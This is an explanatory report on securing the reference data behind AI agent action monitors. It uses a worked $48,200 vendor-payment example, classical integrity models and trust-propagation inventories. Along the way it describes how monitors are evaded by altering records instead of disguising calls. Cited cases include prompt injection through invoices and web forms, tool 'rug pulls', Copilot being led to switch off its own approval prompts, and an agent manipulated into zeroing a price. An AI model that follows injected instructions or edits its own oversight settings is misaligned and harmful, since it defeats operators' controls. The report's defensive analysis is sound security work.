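# The reference data that AI agent monitors rely on and who can change it

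## What an action monitor checks and what it takes on trust

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is any function that other software offers to the agent, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file or making a payment. The agent produces a tool call, which names the tool and supplies its arguments, for example pay(account, amount), and the surrounding software runs it. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) places the security boundary of such systems at the tool call and treats every call as an access decision about whether this agent may take this action, with these arguments, at this moment.

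An action monitor receives each proposed tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Some of the calls it stops are plain errors, but the larger worry is prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in material the agent reads to make the agent act for them. An instruction hidden in an invoice reaches the language model as text, just as the operator's own instructions do, and models do not reliably tell the two apart. Chinaei names poisoned emails, malicious web content and tampered responses from other services as the dominant route of real attacks.

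A monitor usually needs more than the proposed call to decide whether to allow it. For example, pay(account, amount) gives an account number and an amount, but doesn't show whether the account belongs to the right company, so the monitor has to look that up. In this report, reference data means everything the monitor consults outside the proposed call, including lists, records, past approvals and the monitor's own rules.

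### A payment of $48,200

Consider a company whose accounts-payable agent reads incoming invoices and proposes payments. The company keeps a vendor master file, a central file of its vendors with their contacts and bank accounts, and each vendor has one entry in it, the vendor record. An invoice for $48,200 arrives and the agent proposes to pay it. The monitor's rule is "pay only the account on the vendor record, up to $50,000". Written out, the test is:

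allow the payment if account = R(vendor) and amount ≤ L

Here R(vendor) is the account number in the vendor's record and L is the limit, $50,000. The monitor reads the account and the amount from the tool call, and R and L from storage.

Suppose a thief wants the $48,200. The thief's account is not the one on the vendor record, so a call that openly proposes to pay it fails the first half of the test. The thief can get around this by disguising the call, so that the monitor misreads what it will do, or by leaving the call plain and changing the record. Once R(vendor) holds the thief's account number, the payment passes.

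Current monitors are weak at recognising disguised commands. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) built a gate that classifies each command by its consequences after an agent chooses it and before the machine runs it. They tested the gate on risky commands rewritten to have the same effect. It rated the rewritten command at least as serious as the original in 52% of cases, averaged over the rewriting techniques. This poor score reflects a fault in how the gate reads commands, and reading them more accurately would raise it.

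If someone has changed a vendor record to show a thief's account number, reading the agent's calls more accurately won help the monitor catch the payment. The monitor compares the account number in the payment with the one on file and correctly finds that they match. Its log shows a payment under the limit to the account on file. If the monitor refers the payment to a person, that person will probably check the same vendor record and approve it too. A single change redirects the payment for every later invoice from that vendor until somebody notices. The agent may not be involved in the change at all. A clerk can update the bank details after reading a forged letter, and companies have lost a great deal of money that way.

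### The reference monitor and its three requirements

The idea of checking every action before it happens is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The hard case was a malicious user with a legitimate login, who could write and run any program on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's answer, a reference monitor that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute, in each cell.

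Anderson attached three requirements to any working version of this idea:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can make it approve anything.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in every case.

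These tests were hard for the systems of the day to meet. Anderson applied them to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

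Researchers still judge agent monitors by these requirements. Taneja and Weber apply them to their own gate and concede that it only partly meets the one about tampering. They assume that nobody compromises the configuration entry that switches the gate on, the gate's program, or the ledger holding the track record that determines when the gate may stop asking a person. Nothing protects these from the agent, which can run commands on the same machine. Digests and signatures on the ledger entries reveal later edits to the history, but they do not prevent the agent from disabling the gate beforehand. Chinaei similarly assumes that the attacker controls content the agent reads but cannot modify the monitor.

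### Why a tamper-proof program is not enough

Suppose that an engineer meets all three of Anderson's requirements for the program. The verdict is still a function of two inputs:

verdict = f(call, D)

where f is the program and D is the reference data. Sealing f fixes how the verdict depends on D. It does nothing to fix D. In the payment example, an engineer could prove every line of the monitor correct and lock it in hardware, and a single edit to one field of the vendor record would still turn "block" into "allow" for the thief's account.

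Anderson wrote in 1972 that "an external authority" decides which references each user may make, which left the content of the list to somebody outside the mechanism. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) placed the protection policy in a data base that already encodes the decision. It defines a system as having integrity if the system keeps to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is any good. By this definition, a monitor that pays whatever account is on file has integrity.

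MITRE also listed the ways one part of a system can corrupt another, including direct modification and supplying false data. It compared a direct threat to a knife attack and an indirect one to poison in the victim's food. It advised that the security kernel, the part of the operating system that implements the reference monitor, use no data from outside itself except the arguments that callers pass in. The kernel should copy those arguments into protected storage and validate them.

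That advice won't work for a payment monitor, because vendors change banks and someone in the finance department has to be able to record the new account. People outside the monitor must therefore be able to change the data whose accuracy it most depends on.

### Where the rules and the facts come from

Modern access-control standards show this dependence by splitting the work into four roles. The fullest description is in *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a specification from the industry standards body OASIS.

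| Role in the standard | What happens there | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy administration point | Somebody writes the rules | The finance department sets "account on the vendor record, up to $50,000" |
| Policy information point | The system fetches facts | A lookup returns the vendor's account from the vendor master file |
| Policy decision point | The system evaluates the rules against the request and the facts | The monitor compares account numbers and amounts |
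| Policy enforcement point | The system carries out the decision | The payment goes ahead or stops |

First, the administration point writes the rules and makes them available to the decision point. When a request arrives, the enforcement point passes it on for a decision. If the decision point needs more facts, it requests them, and a component called the context handler gets them from the information point. The decision point then evaluates the policy and returns a result, which the enforcement point carries out. OASIS allows for a repository between the administration point and the decision point. An agent system would call this repository its policy store, and the monitor loads its rules from there.

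The last two rows of the table cover what engineers usually call the monitor. The first two rows supply its reference data, which can be wrong even when it is correctly formatted. The decision point can return "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" or "Indeterminate". A missing account number can lead to "Indeterminate", which draws attention, but a wrong account number in the right format leads to "Permit".

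The draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps all four roles. It notes that policies may be stored in a database and that, in a large enterprise, the information systems, human resources, legal and finance departments may each manage some elements of the policy. A fair number of people could therefore change D, in addition to anyone who can edit a vendor's bank details.

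### Biba: keep less trusted writers away from more trusted data

Who, then, should be able to write to the reference data? The 1977 MITRE study gives one of the two classical answers, which computer scientists call the Biba model after its author. Every object (a file or record) gets an integrity level according to the damage that sabotage of it could do. Every subject (a user's running program) gets one according to how far its user can be trusted, and no higher than its task requires. The strictest version of the model has three rules:

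- A subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as its own.
- A subject may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own.
- A subject may call on another subject only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

The second rule blocks direct tampering. The first restricts reading because a trusted program that reads untrustworthy data may carry that data into a trusted record. Together, the two rules ensure that when information passes from one object to another through any chain of programs, each of which reads one object and writes the next, the level of the objects never rises along the chain. Whatever the last object receives therefore started at a level at least as high as that object's own.

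This is a strong guarantee for reference data because it covers every write path, meaning any route, direct or through other people and systems, by which a record can change. For example, text in an email might reach the vendor record through a clerk's spreadsheet and a nightly import. The theorem rules out that whole chain without anyone having to foresee it.

The rules are very restrictive. An agent that reads email from strangers must run at the level of that email. It may still read the vendor record but not change it, as the company wants. But the third rule, taken literally, also forbids the agent to call the payment system. Worse, the rules block a vendor's genuine new bank details along with forged ones, because both come from outside. MITRE recommended this strict version but acknowledged that it would be too cumbersome for some environments. It also offered a looser version that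 drops the first rule, but each program must then check for itself what it reads.

In another variant, an object drops to the level of any less trusted program that modifies it. This reveals the damage but doesn't prevent it. MITRE thought this variant unsuitable because careless use would reduce everything to the lowest level. Chinaei applies a similar rule in agent monitoring, giving data from several sources the lowest trust level among them. The scale runs from tool descriptions at the bottom to the operator's instructions at the top.

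Such a scale depends on labelling the sources correctly. A company would normally label its own vendor master file as a trusted source, so the monitor would accept the file's values without further checking. If a false account number entered the file last month, the lookup would still return it labelled as trusted. A digital signature on the response would not help, because it shows which system sent the value but not how the value got into that system.

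### Clark and Wilson: change trusted data only through approved procedures

The second classical answer came from commerce. In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, who worked at an accounting firm, published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about secrecy, and that bookkeepers had developed defences against both long before computers. Their model is based on two ideas.

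Under the rule of well-formed transactions, people can change protected data only by running procedures that somebody has certified to take the data from one valid state to another, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires a matching entry for every change to the books. The system stores which user may run which procedure on which data, and each procedure logs enough for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. The strict Biba rules provide no way for outside input to become protected data, but here a certified procedure can take an untrusted value and either convert it into valid protected data or reject it. A change of bank account could enter the vendor record this way.

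The other idea is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person or program can complete it alone. Clark and Wilson give the example of a purchase, in which one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the arrival of the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. If a different person performs each step, the books should match what happened unless some of those people conspire. The principle also applies to the controls themselves, so whoever certifies a procedure, or changes the list of who may run it, may not also run it.

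The payment example needs both ideas. A procedure can confirm that a new account number has the right number of digits and that an authorised employee entered it, but it cannot determine from the digits whose account it is. Someone has to look outside the system to find that out, and separation of duties is meant to ensure that this is not the person who asked for the change. Current standards retain the principle. OASIS uses a high-value payment that needs approval from more than one individual, acting in different capacities, as an example of what a policy must be able to express.

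An AI agent can undo this separation of duties without breaking any rule. If a company gives its accounts-payable agent credentials both to update vendor records and to propose payments, one program performs two steps that different people used to handle, and a single injected instruction can steer both. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if they get their facts from different sources, because otherwise the same forged email can mislead both.

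## Listing the records a monitor relies on

Biba's levels and Clark and Wilson's certified procedures both apply to particular files and records, so somebody has to know which ones need protecting. For an action monitor, that list seldom exists. The rules may sit in one system, the vendor accounts in another and the exchange rates in a third, each with a different owner. An engineer can draw up the list by taking the monitor's rules one at a time:

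1. Write the rule out as a test, with a name for every value in it.
2. Mark each value that does not come from the proposed tool call.
3. For each marked value, write down where the monitor fetches it, how old the monitor's copy can be and what happens if the value is missing.
4. Do the same for whatever follows the verdict. If the monitor refers a payment to a person, the records that person consults go on the list too.

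In the payment test, account = R(vendor) and amount ≤ L, R and L get a mark because they come from storage. "Vendor" also gets a mark, because the agent's proposed action, pay(account, amount), doesn't name a vendor and the monitor has to identify it from some other source. If the monitor relies on the agent to identify the vendor, a thief who has registered as a small supplier could have a large supplier's invoice paid to the account on the thief's own record, and the payment would still pass the test.

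The amount, 48,200, is also incomplete because it has no currency, and the limit is in dollars. If the invoice is in euros and the euro is worth $1.10, the payment comes to $53,020, which is over the limit. A monitor using an old rate of $1.02 would calculate $49,164 and let the payment through.

The age in step 3 is the age of the monitor's copy, not the time since anyone last confirmed the fact. A lookup can give the monitor a second-old copy of an account number that nobody has confirmed for six years.

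Builders often adopt a general rule for missing values, such as "deny on error", and then depart from it in the details. Microsoft (2026) offers the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software with a policy engine that intercepts each agent action before it runs. The toolkit includes a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which many agents reach their tools. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), the draft specification for this gateway, requires every component to deny on error. Yet under this draft, an empty allowlist permits every tool, although an allowlist should refuse anything it doesn't list. A request for more spending money succeeds if nobody has set a budget. If the public database of software vulnerabilities is unreachable, the gateway returns an empty list of vulnerabilities, and the draft describes this too as failing closed (denying on error).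 The inventory therefore needs to record what the system actually does when each value is missing.

### How rules reach the monitor

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists about a dozen agent gateways and names Rego, Cedar and CEL among the languages for writing their rules. Rego is the language used by Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. The engine downloads rules and data together in a compressed archive called a bundle, and enforces the new contents as soon as it has loaded them. With the sample configuration in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, it checks for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds.

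If the bundle server is unreachable when the engine starts, the engine can load the last bundle it saved to disk. It also keeps its existing bundle if a new one fails a signature check. In both cases the monitor keeps running, but its rules may be out of date. The entry for missing rules should then read "last saved copy, age unknown".

Microsoft's toolkit can use several sets of rules at once. The company's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* shows how to load plain configuration files from a folder, Rego rules from a file or a central server, and rules written in Amazon Web Services' Cedar language from another file. An optional "entities" file supplies facts for the Cedar rules, such as an agent's role and team or a dataset's classification.

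The toolkit tries the configuration files first, in order of priority, and stops at the first rule that matches. If none matches, it tries the other engines in the order the operator registered them, then applies a default action. A broad rule in a configuration file can therefore determine whether a payment is allowed before the toolkit reaches a stricter rule in Cedar. The inventory should include the priorities, the registration order and the default action.

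The engine that evaluates the rules also belongs on the list. If a machine lacks the full Rego or Cedar software, the toolkit falls back on a simpler built-in evaluator, which handles only common patterns and which Microsoft considers suitable for development and testing. A missing program on one server can therefore change how the monitor applies a rule that nobody has edited. The rule files that come with the toolkit are samples, and Microsoft tells operators to review and adapt them before production use.

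### How facts reach the monitor

A policy engine normally works from a copy of the facts. Open Policy Agent's *External Data* sets out five ways to supply that copy:

| Route | How the fact arrives | How old it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Login token | The login system packs a user's attributes, such as group membership, into a signed token | As old as the last login |
| Request | The software asking for a decision adds the fact | As old as that software's own copy |
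| Bundle | The engine downloads the fact along with the rules | The delay from the source to the bundle server, plus the delay from there to the engine |
| Push | A separate program writes changes into the engine | The delay from the source to that program, plus the delay from there to the engine |
| Lookup | The engine queries the source while deciding | Current, unless a cache supplies the answer |

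In the documentation's example, the bundle server copies the source every five minutes and the engine fetches a new bundle every two, so the engine can be seven minutes behind. In the payment example, if the finance department corrects a vendor's account at 10:00, the monitor might still approve payments to the old account until 10:07.

A lookup removes this delay but makes each decision depend on the network. Open Policy Agent's lookup functions do not retry, so a slow or unavailable source can leave the engine with no decision to return. The calling software has to handle that case. If it stops a payment only when the answer is "deny", the payment goes ahead when there is no answer.

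Facts included in the request are easy to overlook. Microsoft's engine keeps no record between decisions, so each request has to include any context the engine needs. In Microsoft's tutorial, the request includes the agent's role and the tool's name, and a sample rule allows anything when the role is "admin". The role arrives in the same message as the proposed call but is not part of it, so the engineer has to mark it and find out which program filled it in.

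### Allowlists and business records

Allowlists can cover sites, commands, tools or payees. Microsoft's gateway has separate lists of denied tools, allowed tools and sensitive tools that need approval. It checks them in that order, then checks how many calls the agent has made. An empty list of allowed tools permits everything, so an engineer who deletes the last entry lets the agent use every tool that the other two lists don't cover.

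Each entry on an allowlist is a name, and some other record determines what the name refers to. That record is the internet's directory of addresses for a site, the program the machine has stored under that name for a command, and the vendor record for a payee. A tool's name can also refer to different things. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's current specification, recommends that names be unique only within one server (a program that offers tools). Two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and the servers themselves may share a name. An entry for a tool should therefore identify its server by something the company itself assigned.

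Business records include the vendor master file and the staff directory. A prototype from Oracle, which uses Open Policy Agent, relies on a directory to decide whether to allow an action. It accepts only identities that Oracle's cloud identity service has verified, then looks up the person's groups and converts them to roles through a configuration file. If none of the groups has a role, the prototype refuses the action. This works well when data is missing, but it doesn't catch data that is wrong. For example, an employee who has moved to another department but is still in the old group keeps the old role.

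### What a tool's supplier says about the tool

Through MCP, an agent's software (the client) requests a list of tools from each server. Every entry has a name and normally a description in plain language, together with a schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. It may also have annotations, which are the supplier's statements about how the tool behaves. The project's developers, in a post by Model Context Protocol (2026), explain the four that matter for risk:

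| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its surroundings unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it changes things, can it destroy them? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes |

The assumed answers are cautious, although clients differ in how strictly they apply them. Clients most often use annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool without asking but ask before running a destructive one. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses annotations in its approval decisions, as Vaughan describes in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026).

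Suppose the supplier of the accounts-payable software marks a tool called lookup_vendor as read-only, so the monitor lets it run unchecked. In a later release, the tool also updates the vendor's contact details from the latest invoice. The read-only annotation is now false, and an unchecked call can change the vendor record, even if the supplier meant no harm.

The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The reference page for the protocol's software kit, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, instructs clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Neither document specifies which servers to trust. According to the project's post, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. In those clients, installing a tool also turns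 its supplier's statements into reference data.

The protocol's designers argued about this from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. They compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting the client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol now argues that a policy engine can still compare hints with other evidence, but that a guarantee has to come from network controls or from running the tool in isolation.

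A monitor can make some use of untrusted hints if they can only make it stricter. If a supplier says that a tool is destructive, asking for confirmation does little harm even when the supplier is wrong. If the supplier says that a tool is read-only, somebody at the company should test the tool and record the result in the company's own list, which the monitor then uses instead of the hint.

Tool descriptions also change. The specification allows a server's tool list to change and lets a client reuse its copy for a set period, five minutes in the specification's example. The list may also differ according to the caller's permissions, so an engineer who inspects it with an administrator's login may not see the same list the agent receives.

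Pinning is the usual defence against such changes. When somebody approves a tool, the monitor stores a hash of its description, which is a short code computed from the text that will almost certainly differ if the text changes. The monitor later recomputes the hash and compares the two. Microsoft's draft specifies separate hashes for the description and the schema, and it requires a critical alert if either changes. It uses the term "rug pull" for an attack in which a supplier gets a harmless tool approved and then alters it.

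A matching hash shows that the description is the one somebody approved, but not that it was ever true or that the program behind it is still the same. Microsoft's draft has hashes for the description and the schema, but neither covers the annotations, which MCP keeps in a separate field. A supplier could therefore switch readOnlyHint from false to true without changing either hash. A builder who relies on annotations should hash the whole entry.

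The draft also leaves the hashes out of the checks it lists for each tool call, so a builder has to connect the alert to something that stops the call. A separate component, which compares tool lists over time, rates a changed description as informational. If that component has no earlier list to compare with, it adopts the current one and reports no change. So if someone deletes the stored list, or loses it when moving to a new server, the component accepts whatever the supplier is now sending.

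### Labels, counters, approvals and notes

Some monitors depend on labels that mark which sources are trusted or which files are sensitive. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, works out what the command did from the program's requests to the operating system, and keeps the result only if the rules permit it. The user writes patterns that give files and sites their starting labels, and anything that matches no pattern gets a default label.

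In the paper's example, a company's inventory file is labelled Sensitive and everything else Public, and the agent may upload only public files. The agent uploads a status report, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the inventory into the report, and Tether changes the report's label to Sensitive. When the agent repeats the upload command word for word, Tether blocks it. In the previous section's notation, the call is the same but D has changed.

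On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excluded attacks through services it could not trace and attacks that broke no rule about the flow of data. Sistla and colleagues used a single policy but gave each task its own starting labels, so these results depend on someone choosing suitable labels. If the default label is Public, for example, a password file that matches no pattern can leave the machine.

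Counters record how much of an allowance an agent has used. A limit of $50,000 per payment won't stop ten payments of $48,200, so the monitor also needs a running total. Microsoft's gateway allows each agent 100 calls in any five minutes by default. Unless the operator connects an external store, the gateway keeps the count in memory, and a restart resets it to zero. The gateway stores each count under the agent's name, so the draft has it ignore differences in capitalization and spacing, which would otherwise give one agent several allowances.

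A stored approval records that somebody has already agreed to an action. Microsoft's gateway blocks a sensitive call while approval is pending, or if the operator hasn't set up a way to ask for it. Oracle's prototype stores the user's original request, locks it and gives it a time limit, so that an agent asked to show a sales report cannot delete the report. The inventory should state exactly what each approval covers. If the company stores "pay Thursday's invoice from this vendor" and looks up the account only when the payment runs, a change to the vendor record after approval can redirect the payment. Storing the account number and amount with the approval prevents this.

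The agent's own saved notes are the easiest of these records to leave out. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents that combines a permission system with a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Such a memory becomes reference data once a monitor reads it. Sistla and colleagues report that many companies have a second language model review an agent's proposed commands. A designer might reasonably give that model the agent's notes as background. The model could then treat a note reading "vendor confirmed the new account by phone" as approval, even though no person had given it.

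### The inventory for the $48,200 payment

Suppose the company has added two rules to the original one. The monitor may approve at most $200,000 of payments a day, and any payment that would exceed either limit goes to an approver, whose approval lasts 24 hours. The monitor runs on Open Policy Agent and uses bundles with the delays described above.

Some items are easy to miss. The vendor's phone number isn't in any rule, so an engineer finds it only by asking what people do when bank details change. At this company, an employee confirms the change by calling the number on the vendor record, so a thief who has already changed that number will answer the call. The currency table matters whenever an invoice is not in dollars. The list of approvers is a group in the staff directory, and anyone who gets into that group can release a payment of any size.

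The clock determines when the daily total resets to zero and when an approval expires. If it jumps forward a day, the agent gets another $200,000 under the daily limit, and if it moves back a day, yesterday's approvals become valid again.

The last column records what the company's system does now, which is not always what it should do.

| Value | What it is for | Where it comes from | Oldest it can be | If it is missing |
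|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rules | Deciding every payment | Policy store, by bundle | 2 minutes in normal running | The last saved copy stays in force |
| Limits of $50,000 and $200,000 | Capping payments | Data file in the same bundle | 2 minutes | Block |
| Vendor's identity | Choosing which record to compare | Invoice entry that the agent filled in | Date of the entry | Block |
| Vendor's account | Matching the payee | Vendor master file, by bundle | 7 minutes | Block |
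| Vendor's phone number | Confirming new bank details | Vendor record, read by an employee | Years | The employee uses the number on the letter |
| Invoice currency | Reading the amount | Invoice entry | Date of the entry | The monitor assumes dollars |
| Currency table | Converting to dollars | Finance system, loaded nightly | 24 hours | The last rates stay in use |
| Total paid today | Applying the daily limit | Counter in the monitor's memory | Current | The count restarts at zero |
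| List of approvers | Deciding who may release a payment | Staff directory, through a login token | Last login | The payment waits |
| Stored approval | Releasing a payment over a limit | Approvals database | 24 hours | Refer to an approver |
| Clock | Resetting the total and expiring approvals | The server's own time | Current, if it is right | Block |
| Tool description and annotations | Deciding which tools need checks | The software supplier's server | 5 minutes | Treat the tool as able to change data |
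| Pinned hash | Detecting a changed description | Gateway's storage | Date of approval | The current description becomes the approved one |
| Source labels | Deciding which records to accept unchecked | Monitor's configuration | Last edit | Treat the source as untrusted |
| Agent's saved notes | Background for a reviewing model | Agent's memory | No limit | The reviewer decides without them |

The company can fix several of these entries before it checks who can change them. It can block any invoice that states no currency, keep the daily total in storage that survives a restart, and refuse any tool without an approved hash. If the vendor record has no phone number, an employee should get one from a signed contract or another source that predates the request, because whoever forged the letter also chose the number on it.

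## Tracing who can change each record

An inventory shows where each record is, but not who can change it. Asked about the vendor's account number, an administrator might answer "only the clerk", because only the clerk has the edit screen. But the nightly import writes to the same file, and suppliers who fill in the company's web portal determine what the import carries. A second procedure finds these people, again one record at a time:

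1. Write down everyone and everything that can change the record, including administrators, scheduled jobs and anyone who can restore a backup.
2. For each of these writers, write down who can influence it. A program depends on whoever can edit its code or settings, whoever holds its password, and whatever it reads before it writes. A person depends on letters, callers and other records.
3. Repeat step 2 for every new name.
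4. Stop when a full pass adds no new name.

Tracing each field separately is safer, because different people may be able to change a vendor's phone number and its bank account. A branch of the trace can end once it reaches "anyone who can send us an email", since no source is less trustworthy. The other branches still need following, because blocking one route to a record leaves the rest open.

Permission settings show who may write to a record, and logs show who has done so. The engineer needs both, because logs won't reveal a writer who has never used their access. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes a way to compare two logs in a system that registers and manages agents. For every request that the controlling program logged as successful, a verifier looks in the database's log for a change with the same identifier,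 then confirms that the change matches the request exactly. A company can also check the database's log for changes without a matching request, which probably came from a writer missing from the list of writers.

### The minimum rule

The finished list is a graph. An arrow from one name to another means the first can write to or influence the second. The engineer gives each name its own trust level, here untrusted, low, medium or high. For a record, this is how much the company wants to be able to rely on it, and for a person or program, it is how much the company would trust them if nobody misled them.

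A record's effective trust is the minimum of its own level and the levels of all its direct and indirect writers. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the names with arrows into x, then:

T(x) = min(own(x), T(w₁), T(w₂), …)

Each writer's level depends on the levels of its own writers, so the engineer starts with every name at its own level and applies the formula to all of them in rounds until a round changes nothing. The calculation always ends, even if the arrows form a loop, because levels can only fall and there are only four.

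The result is the level of the least trusted party that could change the record alone. Biba's rules forbid flows from low to high trust levels, whereas this calculation accepts the flows a company already has and measures their effect. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses the same minimum in a monitor for AI agents, with only two levels, trusted and untrusted. When an operation combines several values, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The monitor applies this rule to values during a task, while an engineer can apply it to stored records before any task begins.

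Some changes need approval from two parties. If a new account number takes effect only when both a and b approve it, a thief has to mislead both, so together they count as one writer with level max(T(a), T(b)). This holds only if a and b get their information from different sources.

### The vendor record falls from high to untrusted

Suppose the company in the payment example follows the earlier advice on phone numbers. When a letter announces new bank details, the clerk calls the number in the vendor's signed contract before changing anything. The letter is rated untrusted and the contract file is rated high, so this route counts as high under the rule for joint approval.

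The supplier portal feeds the nightly import job, which logs in to the vendor master file through a service account (a login for programs). When the company installed its accounts-payable agent, somebody gave the agent the same account so that it could look up vendors. The agent has instructions only to read, but the account can also write. The arrows form three chains:

- incoming invoices → agent → service account → vendor record
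- supplier portal → import job → service account → vendor record
- clerk → vendor record

| Name | Own level | Direct writers and influences | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming invoices | Untrusted | Anyone | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Agent | Medium | Incoming invoices | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Supplier portal | Low | Suppliers, whom the company rates low | Low | Low | Low |
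| Import job | High | Supplier portal | Low | Low | Low |
| Service account | High | Import job, agent | Medium | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Clerk | High | Letters, but only with the contract check | High | High | High |
| Vendor record | High | Clerk, service account | High | Medium | Untrusted |

A fourth round changes nothing. The company labelled its vendor record "high", but a stranger who sends an invoice might be able to change it.

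The company can find what to fix by working back from the result. If it gives the agent its own read-only login, the service account and the vendor record rise only to low, because the portal still feeds the import. If it also stops the import from copying account numbers, the account field returns to high. The import may still change the vendor's address or phone number, so those fields stay low.

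If the clerk had still called the number on the vendor record, the record would have influenced the clerk, who also writes to it, creating a loop. Once the record's trust level fell to untrusted, the clerk's would have fallen too. Removing the agent's access would then have left both at low, because a supplier could change the phone number through the portal.

The rule doesn't distinguish a record that one stranger might change with great effort from one that any stranger can change in a minute. In many companies, the first calculation will probably rate nearly everything untrusted. The result is still useful for comparing designs, because when you remove an arrow, either the record's level rises or you learn that another path is keeping it low.

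### Six kinds of write path

The calculation is only as good as the list of arrows, and some arrows don't appear on any permission screen.

| Write path | In the payment example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct permission | The clerk edits the account number | Permission settings for each field |
| General tool | The agent raises the $50,000 limit with a tool for editing files | Every folder that the tool can write to |
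| Form or import | A supplier types a new account into the portal | The source of each scheduled import |
| Old version | Someone restores last month's vendor file | The people who can restore backups or republish rules |
| Changed target | A website on the allowlist passes to a new owner | Whatever the name on the list refers to |
| Shared credentials | The agent and the import job use one login | Every person and program that can use the login |

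#### Direct permission

A direct permission is often wider than the task that justified it. In December 2025 the security company Tenable described a test it had run with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making AI agents. Tenable had built a travel agency's AI agent that helped customers update their reservations. The agent's permission to edit a reservation also covered the price, and Tenable's researchers got it to change the price of a trip to zero. A payment monitor that checked the charge against the price in the reservation would have approved the free trip.

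According to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, the weakness was not in the platform's underlying code, so the person who builds the agent has to fix it, for instance by limiting the agent to the date fields and keeping prices in a list it can only read. But Tenable warned that non-technical staff may not see which fields and systems their agents can change, SecurityBrief UK reported.

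#### A general tool that also reaches the file

A tool for editing files can usually edit any file its login gives it access to, which may include the agent's own rules. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* disclosed that Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, could edit the project settings that determined whether it asked the user for approval. Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) reports that a comment in a source file could make Copilot switch off its approval prompts and then run a command. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. Embrace The Red had described a similar weakness in Amp, another coding agent, a few days before disclosing the Copilot flaw, and recommends that security reviewers always look for agents that can change their own configuration.

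By November 2025 Copilot had a guard on edits to sensitive files, but in Copilot Chat versions up to 0.32.4 a prompt injection could still lead the agent to edit the settings, according to VS Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), advisory GHSA-fvj9-444r-2v75. Version 0.32.5 fixed this by guarding newly created files in the same way as changes to existing ones. An engineer who protects a rules file should therefore test whether the agent can create, replace, rename or delete it, as well as edit it.

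A tool's name may not show everything the tool can access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026) records that Copilot's tool for fetching web pages could also open files outside the project folder without the user's approval. The tool read files but did not change them, so the danger was leaked data. According to SentinelOne, the fix restricts the tool to web addresses.

#### A form or import that feeds the record

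Many companies deliberately let strangers add to their records. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, offers a web form that creates a sales lead from a visitor's enquiry, so the visitor needs no login. Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, can later process that lead. In 2025 the security firm Noma showed that instructions planted in the form could make the agent leak customer data, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

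Salesforce responded by restricting Agentforce to sending its output only to a list of trusted web addresses. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the company learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and began enforcing the list on 8 September. The fix doesn't stop strangers from writing to the lead record, so the lead stays untrusted in the minimum calculation.

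A false value can also do harm without any hidden instruction. Dongol considers an agent whose user asks it to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and compares it with a reference agent that never obeys instructions in untrusted content. If the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, an agent that obeys it pays Mallory. But the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice's payee field named her. The payment therefore passes Dongol's test, because the attacker could have achieved the same result with a false payee field. So training an agent to resist prompt injection doesn't protect a company whose portal accepts false account numbers.

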